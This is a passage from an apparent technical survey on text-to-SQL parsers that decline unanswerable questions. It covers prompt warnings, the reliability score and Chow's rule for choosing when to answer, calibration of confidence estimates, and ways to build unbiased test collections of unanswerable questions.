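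- Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The shortfall in abstention relative to answering was larger in the reasoning models. On unanswerable tasks, they needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning text to identify what was missing, and then carried on.
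- Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, switched reasoning on and off in 13 models and asked about features of the game Minecraft that were newer than the models' sources. Without reference pages, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight models, by 14 percentage points on average, and raised it in none. With reference pages, the effect varied from model to model.
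- *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 instructions for robots, some of them impossible or ambiguous. Higher reasoning levels led to fewer refusals.
- Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, asked agents to fix software bugs that someone had already fixed. More reasoning effort made no significant difference to how often GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone.

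None of these experiments used SQL, and PremiseSQL did not compare reasoning settings. The closest case is probably DeclineCraft with reference pages, since a parser also has its source of information, the schema, in the prompt. On that evidence, developers should not assume that reasoning will help or hurt, so they need to test their own model with reasoning on and off.

### Rules and examples in the prompt

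Saxer and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, with the schema of their cancer database and rules for when to reply "unanswerable question". They then added up to five examples of answerable questions with their SQL, up to five unanswerable questions with the correct refusal, or both. The software picked the examples most similar to each new question.

The test set had 80 unanswerable questions, ten in each of eight categories. GPT-4o wrote candidate questions, and the researchers selected and checked them. The model recognized 37% of the questions as unanswerable when given only the rules, and close to 80% when also given both kinds of example.

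| Category | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Not a task for SQL | about 0.6 with rules alone, nearly all with both kinds of example |
| Missing column | about 0.6 with rules alone, nearly all with both kinds of example |
| Outside the domain | about 0.6 with rules alone, nearly all with both kinds of example |
| Missing value | 0.3 with rules alone, at most 0.5 |
| Ambiguous column | at most 0.3 |
| Ambiguous value | better than ambiguous column, especially with unanswerable examples |
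| Missing context ("the genes that cause it") | about half with rules alone, all with both kinds of example |
| Unclear comparison ("more reliable") | 0.9 with both kinds of example |

Each category has only ten questions, so a score of 0.5 means five questions, and small differences are weak evidence. The results broadly match those of PremiseSQL, with missing columns and tasks beyond SQL being easy and a choice between two plausible columns being hard. However, examples helped with some kinds of ambiguity, while PremiseSQL's warning mostly did not.

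Answerable examples alone helped more than unanswerable examples alone, with average detection of 0.49 against 0.43. Perhaps the answerable examples showed the model what a question that fits this database looks like, which a prompt that lists only refusals does not.

The 80% is probably optimistic for a new system. The unanswerable examples came from the same set of 80 questions, with only the question under test removed, so the model often saw similar questions. Real users will ask questions that resemble no stored example.

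It is also uncertain whether these prompts make the model refuse more answerable questions. On 99 answerable questions, accuracy was about 50% with the rules and 60% with answerable examples, and adding unanswerable examples did not lower it. But the model got about 40% of these questions wrong with or without the unanswerable examples, and it may have begun to refuse some of them without any change in accuracy.

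### What prompting can be relied on for

The most useful change to the prompt is to state that refusal is acceptable. In an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left code alone that had already been fixed in 60.5% of tasks when it received only the bug report. With an instruction to reproduce the bug first, the rate fell to 47.5%. Adding that the model could abstain if there was nothing to fix raised the rate to 88.5%. Instructing a parser to inspect the schema carefully may similarly do little unless the prompt also allows it to return no query.

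The same instruction did harm when the bug was only half fixed. GPT-5.4 mini should still have changed the code in these tasks, but the instruction cut the share in which it did from about 24% to 6%. This is similar to the refusals of original questions in PremiseSQL.

Long definitions in the prompt seem to add little. Sullutrone and colleagues compared a prompt containing their full list of question types with one that distinguished only answerable, ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Explanations for unanswerable questions were about equally good with both prompts. They were slightly worse with the full list on one dataset and slightly better on the other.

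Splitting the work into separate calls looks more promising, at least for ambiguity. Xu and colleagues used one call to list the possible readings of a request and further calls to write a query for each. On 111 open requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for 64 when a single call asked for all readings at once, and for 78 with separate calls. GPT-6 Sol went from 47 to 62. The method did no worse on clear requests, but it took about 2.5 calls per request instead of one.

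Even in a separate call, the check depends on a language model's own judgement. *LatentRefusal* (2026) warns that prompting a model to refuse is sensitive to wording and can fail exactly when the model hallucinates (invents something its input does not support). A model that takes "attendance" to mean "capacity" while writing SQL may make the same mistake when asked whether the question is answerable.

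A warning in the prompt is a sensible first filter for requests that openly contradict themselves, clash with the schema or ask for something SQL cannot do. PremiseSQL's warning caught around nine in ten of these without any training. It is much less reliable for missing values, missing links and ambiguous columns.

A prompt also doesn't let the operator set the rate of false refusals. Given the same warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote queries for 99.5% of the original questions and DeepSeek V3.2 for 45.5%. After changing its model or prompt, a team should therefore rerun a set of paired questions from its own database and count both the flawed questions that get a query and the sound ones that don't.

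## Setting the price of a wrong answer and of a refusal

To judge whether a warning in the prompt is worth the correct answers it loses, a team has to assign a value to each outcome. Execution accuracy already does this, but it rewards guessing because it scores a correct answer as 1 and everything else, including a refusal, as 0.

### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Suppose a parser has written a query that is correct with probability p. Returning it has an expected score of

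p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Declining scores 0, the same as a wrong query, so guessing is never worse and is better whenever the query has any chance of being right. An unanswerable question has no right query, so guessing and declining both score 0, and the system still gains nothing by declining.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a language model graded by a known rule: 1 for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They prove that refusing never gives the highest expected score when one of finitely many responses must be correct but it is uncertain which. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the responses, at least one has a positive chance of being correct, so its expected score is higher than that of any refusal. They also found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

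Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%. It also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a team that looks only at accuracy would reject the method.

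### The reliability score

Lee and colleagues proposed a different set of prices for TrustSQL, the reliability score or RS(c).

| Question | What the system does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | returns a correct query | 1 |
| Answerable | declines | 0 |
| Answerable | returns a wrong query | −c |
| Unanswerable | declines | 1 |
| Unanswerable | returns any query | −c |

RS(c) is the average score over all test questions, usually written as a percentage. The penalty c is the number of correct answers that one wrong output cancels. At c = 0, wrong outputs carry no penalty, and if every question is answerable, RS(0) equals execution accuracy. At c = 10, one wrong output cancels ten correct ones. At the strictest setting, c = N, where N is the number of test questions, a single wrong output makes the total negative even if every other output is right.

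The score adapts an earlier one for questions about images, from *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022). That work had in mind users with visual impairments, who often cannot check an answer themselves. The earlier score also subtracts c for a wrong answer, but it gives 0 for every refusal, while the adapted score gives 1 for a correct refusal. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), which also deals with image questions, notes that the choice between 1 and 0 can change how methods rank.

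The next table compares three imaginary systems on 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable.

| | Answers everything | Answers selectively | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct | 64 | 49 | 0 |
| Answerable, wrong | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Answerable, declined | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| RS(0) | 64 | 69 | 20 |
| RS(10) | −296 | 59 | 20 |
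| RS(N), with N = 100 | −3,536 | −31 | 20 |

At c = 10, the first system scores 64 − 10 × 36 = −296 and the second scores 49 + 20 − 10 = 59. The second is ahead even at c = 0, because its 20 correct refusals outweigh the 15 correct answers it gives up. It also scores higher than a system that declines every question, as long as c is below 49.

Lee and colleagues consider a system deployable if its score is above zero. That bar is too low, because a useful system has to beat a program that declines every question, and such a program scores 20 here.

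By this score, the prompt with the warning is better once the penalty c exceeds roughly 0.15, at least on the average figures from PremiseSQL with ten flawed questions in 100. Without a penalty, the two prompts score about the same (66 without the warning and 65 with it). At c = 10, the scores are about −260 without the warning and −200 with it, both worse than the 10 a system would get by declining everything.

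### When to answer

Once c is fixed, the best decision for each question follows from a short calculation. Let p again be the probability that the query is correct, and assume for now that the question is answerable. Returning the query has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), and declining scores 0. The system should therefore answer if

p − c(1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p ≥ c/(1 + c)

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published on the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957 and 1970. The threshold is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.8 for c = 4 and 10/11, or about 0.91, for c = 10. Chow's original version penalizes the refusal instead. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, if the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the system should answer only when p is above 0.8. This is the same threshold as for c = 4.

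The calculation changes if the question may be unanswerable, because declining such a question earns a point. Let e be the probability that no correct query exists. Declining then has an expected score of e × 1 + (1 − e) × 0 = e, and the system should answer if

p − c(1 − p) ≥ e, which means p ≥ (c + e)/(1 + c)

The bar rises by e/(1 + c), so it rises most when the penalty c is small. Suppose a query has p = 0.55, its question has e = 0.2, and c = 1. Answering earns 0.10 on average and declining earns 0.20, so the system should decline, although it would answer under the simple rule. At c = 10, the same e raises the bar only from 0.909 to 0.927. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) derived both versions of the rule in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*. In their experiments, the exact bar changed scores by at most 0.01, on a scale where 1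 is perfect, because an earlier check had already removed most unanswerable questions.

In both formulas, p is the probability that the question is answerable and the query is right, so it can never exceed 1 − e. If e is 0.1, a parser that is 95% sure of its SQL assuming the question is answerable has p = 0.855, which is too low for c = 10. If e is larger than 1/(2 + c), no query can meet the exact threshold. For c = 10 this limit is 1/12, so a system should decline any question with more than about an 8% chance of being unanswerable, and it can do so before writing any SQL.

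### Why p must be calibrated

Chow's rule assumes that p is known exactly, but in practice a system has to estimate it. The estimates are calibrated if 90% of the answers with an estimate of 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other value. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later work found that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off.

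Chow's rule can lose points when the probability estimates are too high, as Song and colleagues' data show. They trained a small classifier to judge whether an agent had correctly answered questions about hospital records. For one agent, 44% of the answers received a raw estimate of 0.9 or more, but only 71% of those were correct. With c = 9 the threshold is 0.9, so Chow's rule would release all of them. They would score 0.71 − 9 × 0.29 = −1.90 on average, while a refusal never scores below 0.

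A language model's own probabilities can be just as misleading. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, measured the expected calibration error. It groups queries by their estimated probability, takes the gap between the average estimate and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Spider, the error was 0.42. They then applied Platt scaling, which replaces each estimate s with

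sigmoid(w₀ + w₁ × logit(s))

Here logit maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, and sigmoid reverses this. The two weights are fitted on a separate set of questions with known results. Platt scaling reduced the error to 0.04. Song and colleagues instead used isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls. This reduced their error on new questions from 0.25 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

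Neither method changes how the queries are ranked, except that isotonic regression can create ties. In the Llama experiment, a correct query had about a 71% chance of getting a higher estimate than a wrong one, before and after Platt scaling. Calibration therefore helps the system apply the right threshold but doesn't make it better at telling right queries from wrong ones. A parser with 70% accuracy that assigned 0.7 to every query would be perfectly calibrated, but under Chow's rule it would release all of its queries or none. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 or 0), penalizes such uninformative estimates.

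Calibration can also fail when the questions change. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, found that calibration worked on hospital questions similar to the training data, but confidence estimates remained poorly calibrated even after correction on test sets with new databases, new query structures or longer queries. A team should fit the correction on questions from its own database and check it again after changing the schema or the model.

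Stating the penalty in the prompt is not enough. In their later paper, Kalai and colleagues told four models how much credit an abstention would earn, which is equivalent to setting a penalty for errors. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. These were models from 2025 answering trivia questions, and newer ones may be better at judging when they are likely to be wrong.

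### Coverage and selective risk

A team can also describe a system without choosing a penalty, by giving two figures:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

In the earlier example, the system that answers everything has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 36%, while the selective system has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 2%. Raising the threshold for p normally lowers both coverage and risk. Song and colleagues measured this for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

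| Bar for p | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 52% | 40 | 44 |
| 0.5 (c = 1) | 38% | 27% | 28 | 10 |
| 0.8 (c = 4) | 17% | 14% | 15 | 2 |
| 0.9 (c = 9) | 3% | 5% | 3 | 0.2 |

The first step is cheap, because it removes 33 wrong answers for about 13 correct ones. The next removes eight for another 13, so it pays only if a wrong answer is at least 1.7 times as bad as a correct one is good. The last removes about two wrong answers for 12 correct ones and needs a penalty above five. (These figures leave out the points for declining unanswerable questions, which were only 3% of the total.)

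If the estimates are calibrated, Chow's rule releases only answers that have at least the required probability of being correct, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps the expected risk at or below 20%. The actual risk is usually lower, as in the table, because many answers have probabilities well above the threshold.

Some organisations may find it easier to name the risk they can accept than to set a penalty. They can fix that risk and compare systems by coverage. Whitehead and colleagues did this with a model that answered over 70% of image questions correctly. At a risk of 1%, the model could answer only 6.8% of the questions when it used its own probabilities to decide which to answer. A separately trained check raised this to 15.6%.

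### Weaknesses of the score

The reliability score depends heavily on the share of test questions that are unanswerable. That share is 50% in TrustSQL and about 3% in Song and colleagues' test set. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that ranked teams by RS(10) on a test set where the share was 20%. If the selective system from the example behaved the same way on answerable questions, and the same way on unanswerable ones, at all three shares, its RS(10) would be 74 at 50%, 59 at 20% and 50 at 3%. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, and a team should reweight them to the share of unanswerable questions it expects from its own users.

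Reweighting can also change which part of a system looks valuable. In Song and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o at c = 1, the check for unanswerable questions produced 4% of the total gain on the original test set. It produced about half of the gain when they reweighted the test set so that a third of the questions were unanswerable.

A false refusal loses only the point that a correct answer would have earned. Lee and colleagues justify this by calling such refusals neither desirable nor undesirable. That is hard to accept for a user with a deadline, and the selective system refuses 30 of the 80 answerable questions. One remedy is to subtract a second penalty, d, for each false refusal. The confidence threshold for answering a question known to be answerable then becomes (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 10 and d = 1, it falls from 0.91 to 0.82. The selective system's score drops from 59 to 29,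 and the score for declining everything drops from 20 to −60. Whitehead and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to penalize abstaining, but they kept the score for an abstention at 0 so that a system that abstains exactly when it would be wrong gets a score equal to its accuracy.

The penalty c is hard to choose. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that the ideal value would reflect real harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. Harm also varies from one error to the next. Reporting 2,300 visitors instead of 2,282 is less serious than reporting 6,632, but both errors receive the same penalty. One practical approach is to ask users how sure the system must be for them to prefer its answer to none. If they say t, then c = t/(1 − t), so 80% means c = 4 and 95% means c = 19.

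Setting c = N avoids the choice but makes the penalty depend on the size of the test. The selective system gives one wrong output in 100 questions and scores −31. With the same error rate on the shared task's 1,167 questions, it would score about −1,100. RS(N) is useful for showing whether a system made any mistakes, but not for comparing results across test sets.

A penalty also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the reference answers. If an annotator's faulty query causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, the system loses 1 + c points on that question, or 11 at c = 10. The method for comparing results matters too. When Song and colleagues used a language model to judge whether two results were equivalent, their system with GPT-4o scored 0.21 above declining every question at c = 1, but only 0.03 above it under strict matching.

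### What to report beside the score

The most useful addition is the five counts in the example table. *Twin Worlds* (2026) uses the same division for questions about supplied evidence. From the counts, a reader can recalculate the score for any penalty, any share of unanswerable questions and any charge for false refusals. A report should also give:

- the score of a system that declines everything, and RS(c) for several values of c;
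- coverage and selective risk;
- the false refusal rate (the share of answerable questions declined) and the missed refusal rate (the share of unanswerable questions answered), which *RefusalBench* (2025) lists separately;
- the calibration error and the bar for p, with a note on which questions the developers used to set them.

Results reported with RS(c) should also include its formula, because other metrics share the name. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) criticizes a "Reliability Score" that can reward wrong answers to unanswerable questions, which RS(c) never does.

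None of these figures shows whether a system gave the right reason for refusing. Under RS(c), a system that declines the hall capacity question on the false ground that there is no **show** table still gets a full point. *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore also reports how often a model both declines an unanswerable question and correctly explains the problem.

A high penalty makes the score unstable on a small test. If two of the selective system's 49 correct answers had been wrong, its RS(10) would have fallen from 59 to 37. Song and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling groups of similar questions. At c = 4 and c = 9, none of their five agents was clearly better than a system that declines everything.

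## Collecting unanswerable questions for training and testing

Ordinary text-to-SQL collections contain almost no unanswerable questions, so researchers who want to train or test a system's ability to decline have to create them. They have done this by changing the database, changing the question, or asking users what they want to know. All of these methods can leave patterns that reveal whether a question is answerable, and a system that learns those patterns can score well without checking whether the database holds the answer.

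### Unrelated text

The easiest method is to pair a schema with unrelated text. For TriageSQL, Zhang and colleagues took chat lines and general questions from six datasets and gave each a randomly chosen schema. One of the lines was "But they say they don't have any human side effects, hum!" Real users type such things, so the data should include some of them. But this line is unanswerable with any schema, so a classifier can learn to recognize small talk and ignore the database. Random pairing can also label an answerable question as unanswerable, for example if a question about rivers is paired with a geography database that can answer it.

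TriageSQL's category for tasks beyond SQL has a similar weakness. About 92% of the examples collected for it came from datasets of statements about tables, and a classifier can tell a statement from a question by its form alone.

### Removing what a question needs

Another method starts from an answerable question and removes part of the database. In TriageSQL, a program removed one to three of the columns that the reference query used, just as deleting the conductor column made "Who conducts the Northern Symphony?" unanswerable. The program needs only the reference query, and it produced about 96,000 unanswerable questions.

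The labels can be wrong if another column holds the same information as the deleted one. Suppose the orchestra table also had a column for each orchestra's age. "How old is the Riverside Philharmonic?" would still be answerable after year_founded was deleted, but the program would label it unanswerable.

*PRACTIQ* (2024) also changes the database and keeps the question, on the grounds that users often don't know the details of a database. For "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?", a language model replaced the capacity column with separate columns for standing and seating capacity, which made the question ambiguous. To create questions about missing values, the researchers removed the database value that the question mentioned.

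Deletion is harder in a knowledge base, which stores facts as links between two entities, such as (C. Manning, works at, Stanford). Its schema lists the types of entity and the relations between them. Patidar, Faldu and colleagues built the GrailQAbility dataset (*Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, 2022) by deleting parts of Freebase, a large public knowledge base, and checking which questions in an existing collection lost their answers. They deleted entity types first, then relations, entities and single facts. The order matters because the parts depend on one another, so that deleting a relation, for example, also removes every fact that uses it.

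A question with several answers stays answerable until the deletions cut off all of them, so the researchers tracked the facts that led to each answer. They were also more likely to delete little-known elements, since well-known ones are less likely to be missing from a real knowledge base. A third of the 50,507 questions became unanswerable, split almost equally among the four kinds of deletion.

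GrailQAbility uses separate labels for questions that no longer have a valid query and questions whose query still runs but returns nothing. An empty result never means "none" here, because an answer existed until the researchers deleted it.

The deletions also show that a parser can substitute another relation for a missing one. One question, which originally had seven answers, asked which football leagues share a league system with the Highland Football League. After the researchers deleted the relation for league systems, a model used the relation for sports instead and returned 152 leagues.

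Restoring the deleted parts would make every unanswerable question in GrailQAbility answerable again. The dataset therefore contains no irrelevant questions and none with a false assumption, as Patidar and colleagues acknowledge. Another problem is that Freebase is public, so a current language model may have learned some of the deleted facts in training.

### Asking for something that was never there

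For TrustSQL, Lee and colleagues left the databases intact and wrote questions about invented columns, as in the hall capacity example. Some of these columns would fit the database well, such as a duration for each song, while others came from unrelated databases, such as a product category for a table of battles.

This approach avoids the damaged schemas that deletion produces, and it allows tests with near misses like "attendance capacity". But the people who wrote the questions knew the schema, which most users don't. The researchers also describe the columns from unrelated databases as mostly unnatural. They used GPT-4 to check that the questions were truly unanswerable, but this check is weak for questions that GPT-4 misreads.

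*SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025) automated the method. For a table of customers with columns for name, age and region, a language model proposed the missing column "customer segment". A program inserted this column into a query template and kept the query only if it failed to run on the database. The model then turned the failing query into the question "How many customer segments exist per region?"

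The SQUAB program made 513 unanswerable questions about company tables for $7.67. They were harder than questions GPT-4o wrote when given only the table, a description of the category and three examples. On the company tables, four models correctly declined an average of 24% of SQUAB's questions and 46% of the others. On public tables, the averages were 37% and 61%.

A low score can also mean that some labels are wrong. A failed query shows only that no column has the exact name it used. A query for customer segments would fail on a table that calls the column "client_group", though the question might well be answerable. An expert from a company rated a small sample of SQUAB's ambiguous and unanswerable questions, and 88% of the ratings were in the top category.

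A language model can also rewrite answerable questions into unanswerable ones, as in PremiseSQL. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the schema, the question, its SQL and the definition of one flaw to introduce. They told it to keep the wording natural and to give up if no suitable rewrite existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the candidates before people checked them.

| PremiseSQL category | Candidates | Passed the model's check | Approved by people |
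|---|---|---|---|
| Internal text contradiction | 1,108 | 886 | 457 |
| Unclear intent | 1,108 | 673 | 382 |
| Question–schema contradiction | 1,108 | 933 | 350 |
| Semantic gap | 1,108 | 737 | 204 |
| Inexpressible in SQL | 1,107 | 627 | 203 |
| Missing constraint | 2,758 | 692 | 252 |
| External knowledge required | 2,615 | 1,152 | 200 |
| Ambiguity | 4,280 | 708 | 200 |
| Total | 15,192 | 6,408 | 2,248 |

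Of the benchmark's 1,800 flawed questions, 1,600 come from this approved pool. Reviewers rejected 65% of the questions that the model had passed. Approvals stopped at exactly 200 in two categories, perhaps because the reviewers had enough by then, but they still rejected 59% in the other six. A team that relied on the model's check alone would have kept many bad questions. The check may also bias the collection by removing good questions whose flaws the model failed to notice, which are the most useful ones for testing.

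Rewriting gives each flawed question an answerable original for comparison. Saxer and colleagues had no such pairs because they had GPT-4o draft questions from the schema alone. But rewriting still takes its flaws from the researchers' list, which Lin and colleagues warn may miss mistakes that users actually make. Machine-written text can also differ from what users type. Annotators working on *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) found that a model's questions tended to be wordy and to spell out every detail of the answer table; real users would probably be vaguer.

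### Asking the users

For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) collected questions from 222 staff at a South Korean university hospital, including doctors, nurses, and insurance and records staff. They asked respondents to imagine a smart speaker with access to the hospital's records and write down what they would often ask it, without showing them a schema. The poll produced 1,742 questions, which the researchers merged into templates and matched to two public databases of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU.

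Of the 230 templates, 56 were unanswerable. They covered topics such as drug side effects, the date of a patient's next visit, consent forms and phone numbers. These questions are more believable than one about a conductor's aircraft because hospital staff wanted to know the answers.

However, the poll gave respondents examples of what not to ask, including questions that needed outside knowledge, ambiguous questions and questions about the reasons for clinical decisions. The unanswerable questions are therefore mostly ones that people submitted despite the instructions. Lee and colleagues, who organized the 2024 shared task, blame this for the lack of variety in the unanswerable questions. The share of unanswerable templates, 24%, is also a poor guide to how often people would ask such questions without the examples.

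The researchers then produced more questions from the templates by rewording them and filling in names and dates. One validation set has 362 unanswerable questions from at most 56 templates, an average of more than six per template. Every template appears in each part of the data that contains its kind of question, so a developer who studies the unanswerable validation questions has already seen reworded versions of the test questions.

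### Shortcuts in the schema

Deleting columns to make questions unanswerable can create a shortcut, a pattern in the data that lets a classifier get the label right without comparing the question with the schema. If only the unanswerable questions come with schemas that have deleted columns, a classifier can detect signs of the deletion, such as a table of people with no name column.

Zhang and colleagues added a control to prevent this. They also removed one to three columns from the schemas of some answerable questions, but chose columns that the query didn't use. A damaged schema then no longer proves that a question is unanswerable. To measure the effect, they trained and tested a classifier with and without these extra cases. The score used here is F1, which combines precision and recall:

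F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the classifier's "missing information" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of questions with missing information that it labels as such.

| Development set | F1, missing information | F1, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Without the control | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| With the control | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The control changed both the training data and the test questions, so the 0.25 drop is not an exact measure of the shortcut's effect. It does suggest that much of the higher score came from detecting that something was missing, without checking whether the question needed it.

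A stricter design uses each question and each schema once with each label, as in this example from the concert database.

| Question | Schema without conductor | Schema without year_founded |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the Northern Symphony? | unanswerable | answerable |
| When was the Northern Symphony founded? | answerable | unanswerable |

A classifier that uses only the question or only the schema gets half of the four cases right, no better than chance. A program that matches words could still get all four right, since "conducts" resembles "conductor" and "founded" occurs in "year_founded". The collection therefore also needs answerable questions that don't use the column's words ("Who leads the Northern Symphony?") and unanswerable ones that do, such as the one about attendance capacity.

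### Shortcuts in the wording: the case of EHRSQL

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL*, looked for shortcuts in the questions' wording by counting how often each word and short phrase appeared in answerable and unanswerable questions. They used the MIMIC-III part of EHRSQL, which has 9,318 training questions, all answerable, and a validation set of 760 answerable and 362 unanswerable questions.

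| Word | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| department | 1 | 39 |
| you | 1 | 33 |
| appointment | 0 | 25 |
| can | 0 | 23 |
| phone | 0 | 21 |
| effects | 0 | 20 |

Some of these words are fair evidence that a question is unanswerable. MIMIC-III was not designed to store phone numbers or appointments, so a question about them is probably unanswerable, and a hospital could reasonably use a list of such topics as a first filter. But the list would not catch questions about a missing column that nobody had thought of, and it would become wrong if the hospital added phone numbers to the database. Other words, such as "you" and "can", are unrelated to what the database contains.

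To see how much the words could do, Yang and colleagues combined them with a simple measure of confidence. A small language model, T5-base, wrote a query for each question. Its beam score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the query:

beam score = (1/t) × Σ log p(yᵢ | earlier tokens, question)

Here t is the number of tokens and yᵢ is the i-th token. The system declined if the score was below a threshold. With the phrase filter, it also declined any question containing a word or phrase that was much more common in unanswerable validation questions. For single words, the cutoff was a factor of eight.

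The researchers chose the thresholds so that at least 99% of the answers given on the validation set were correct, then calculated F1 on the test set. Here, precision is the share of given answers that are correct, and recall is the share of answerable questions that get a correct answer.

On EHRSQL's hidden test set, using the beam score alone gave an F1 of 22.3 out of 100. All of the system's answers were correct, but it answered only 12.5% of the answerable questions. Using the phrase filter alone gave an F1 of 5.8. Using both gave an F1 of 93.2, and the system correctly answered 90.7% of the answerable questions.

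The jump is so large because of the 99% requirement. If even a few unanswerable questions get high beam scores, the threshold must be strict enough to exclude them, which also excludes most answerable questions. The phrase filter removed many of these high-scoring unanswerable questions, which allowed a much looser threshold, but the parser was no better at determining what the database contained.

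Yang and colleagues then tried to block the shortcut. They couldn't access the hidden test set, so they divided the validation set into a new validation set of 558 questions and a new test set of 564. They put most unanswerable questions with the telltale phrases in the new test set, leaving only about five per phrase in the new validation set. The phrases still indicated which questions were unanswerable, but a developer could no longer learn them from the validation questions. As a control, they also divided the same questions at random into two equal parts.

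| F1 on the test questions | Original | Random split | New split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam score | 22.3 | 44.3 | 60.0 |
| Beam score and phrase filter | 93.2 | 62.9 | 62.1 |
| Entropy | 6.5 | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| Entropy and phrase filter | 66.0 | 63.7 | 59.2 |
| Phrase filter alone | 5.8 | 7.5 | 1.6 |

(Entropy is another measure of confidence, based on the token about which the model was least certain.)

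The drop in the best result from 93.2 to 62.1 overstates the effect of the new split, because the best results on the random split were hardly higher than that. The gains from the phrase filter are better evidence. The filter raised the beam score's result by about 19 points on the random split but only 2 on the new one, and it raised entropy's result by about 28 points on the random split but not at all on the new one.

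The repair is easily undone. When the researchers used lower cutoffs for telltale phrases and left up to nine questions per phrase in the validation set, the filter again raised the beam score's result, from 16.0 to 86.5. The figure of 62 is also an unreliable measure of the task's difficulty, because with T5-large, a bigger version of the same model, the beam score and filter together reached only 16.4 on the new split.

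Yang and colleagues note that some patterns remain in the data and that fully removing them would require new questions. They suggest writing answerable questions that use the same words as the unanswerable ones, such as "In which department did patient 100 stay?" for a database that records this information. The shared task's organizers instead added more varied unanswerable questions from TrustSQL.

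### A procedure for building a collection

The best starting point is a sample of questions users ask before they have seen the schema, without a list of forbidden topics. A team can then build the rest of its collection around this sample.

1. **Make matched pairs.** Give every unanswerable question an answerable partner that differs in one detail. Change the question in some pairs and the schema in others, and when deleting a needed column from one schema, delete an unneeded one from its partner.

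2. **Split by database and by question template.** Zhang and colleagues let no schema appear in more than one part of TriageSQL. With a single database, keep all versions of a template together. If "What is patient 100's gender?" is in the training data, "Tell me patient 200's sex?" tests very little. Both members of a matched pair also belong in the same part.

3. **Run a words-only baseline.** Train a simple classifier on the questions without the schema, and another on the schemas without the questions. If either does clearly better than always guessing the more common label, list the words or columns it relies on and add examples with the opposite label. Do this before training the real system, because later repairs are difficult.

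4. **Keep some types out of the training data.** Users will ask for things that nobody anticipated. In GrailQAbility, the best model produced the right output for 78.7% of unanswerable questions when the missing element had also been missing in training, and for 62.0% when it had not. The hardest new cases combined an unfamiliar missing element with familiar ones from answerable training questions, so the test set should include such mixtures.

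5. **Use a realistic share of unanswerable questions.** Patidar and colleagues chose a third to match earlier datasets, and EHRSQL's validation and test sets also have a third. Neither figure comes from the traffic of a working system. A team can estimate its own share by labelling a random sample of real questions. If the share is small, the test set needs extra unanswerable questions and the scores need reweighting. A test of 1,000 questions with a share of 3% has only 30 unanswerable ones, and if a system declines 24 of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

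6. **Have people review both labels.** Ask a reviewer who knows SQL to try to answer each supposedly unanswerable question with the columns that are left. For TriageSQL's test set, two students chose 500 examples of each type and two others confirmed them. The answerable partners need the same care, because an unnoticed ambiguity there would count a justified refusal as an error.

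## Training a classifier to judge the question first

With labelled questions from its own database, a team can train a classifier that takes a question and a schema and assigns one of a few labels. The parser runs only if the label is "answerable", so the classifier acts as an answerability gate. *Saama Technologies at EHRSQL 2024* (Jabir, Kanakarajan and Sankarasubbu) describes such a system for hospital records, in which one module judges answerability and another writes SQL only for the questions that pass.

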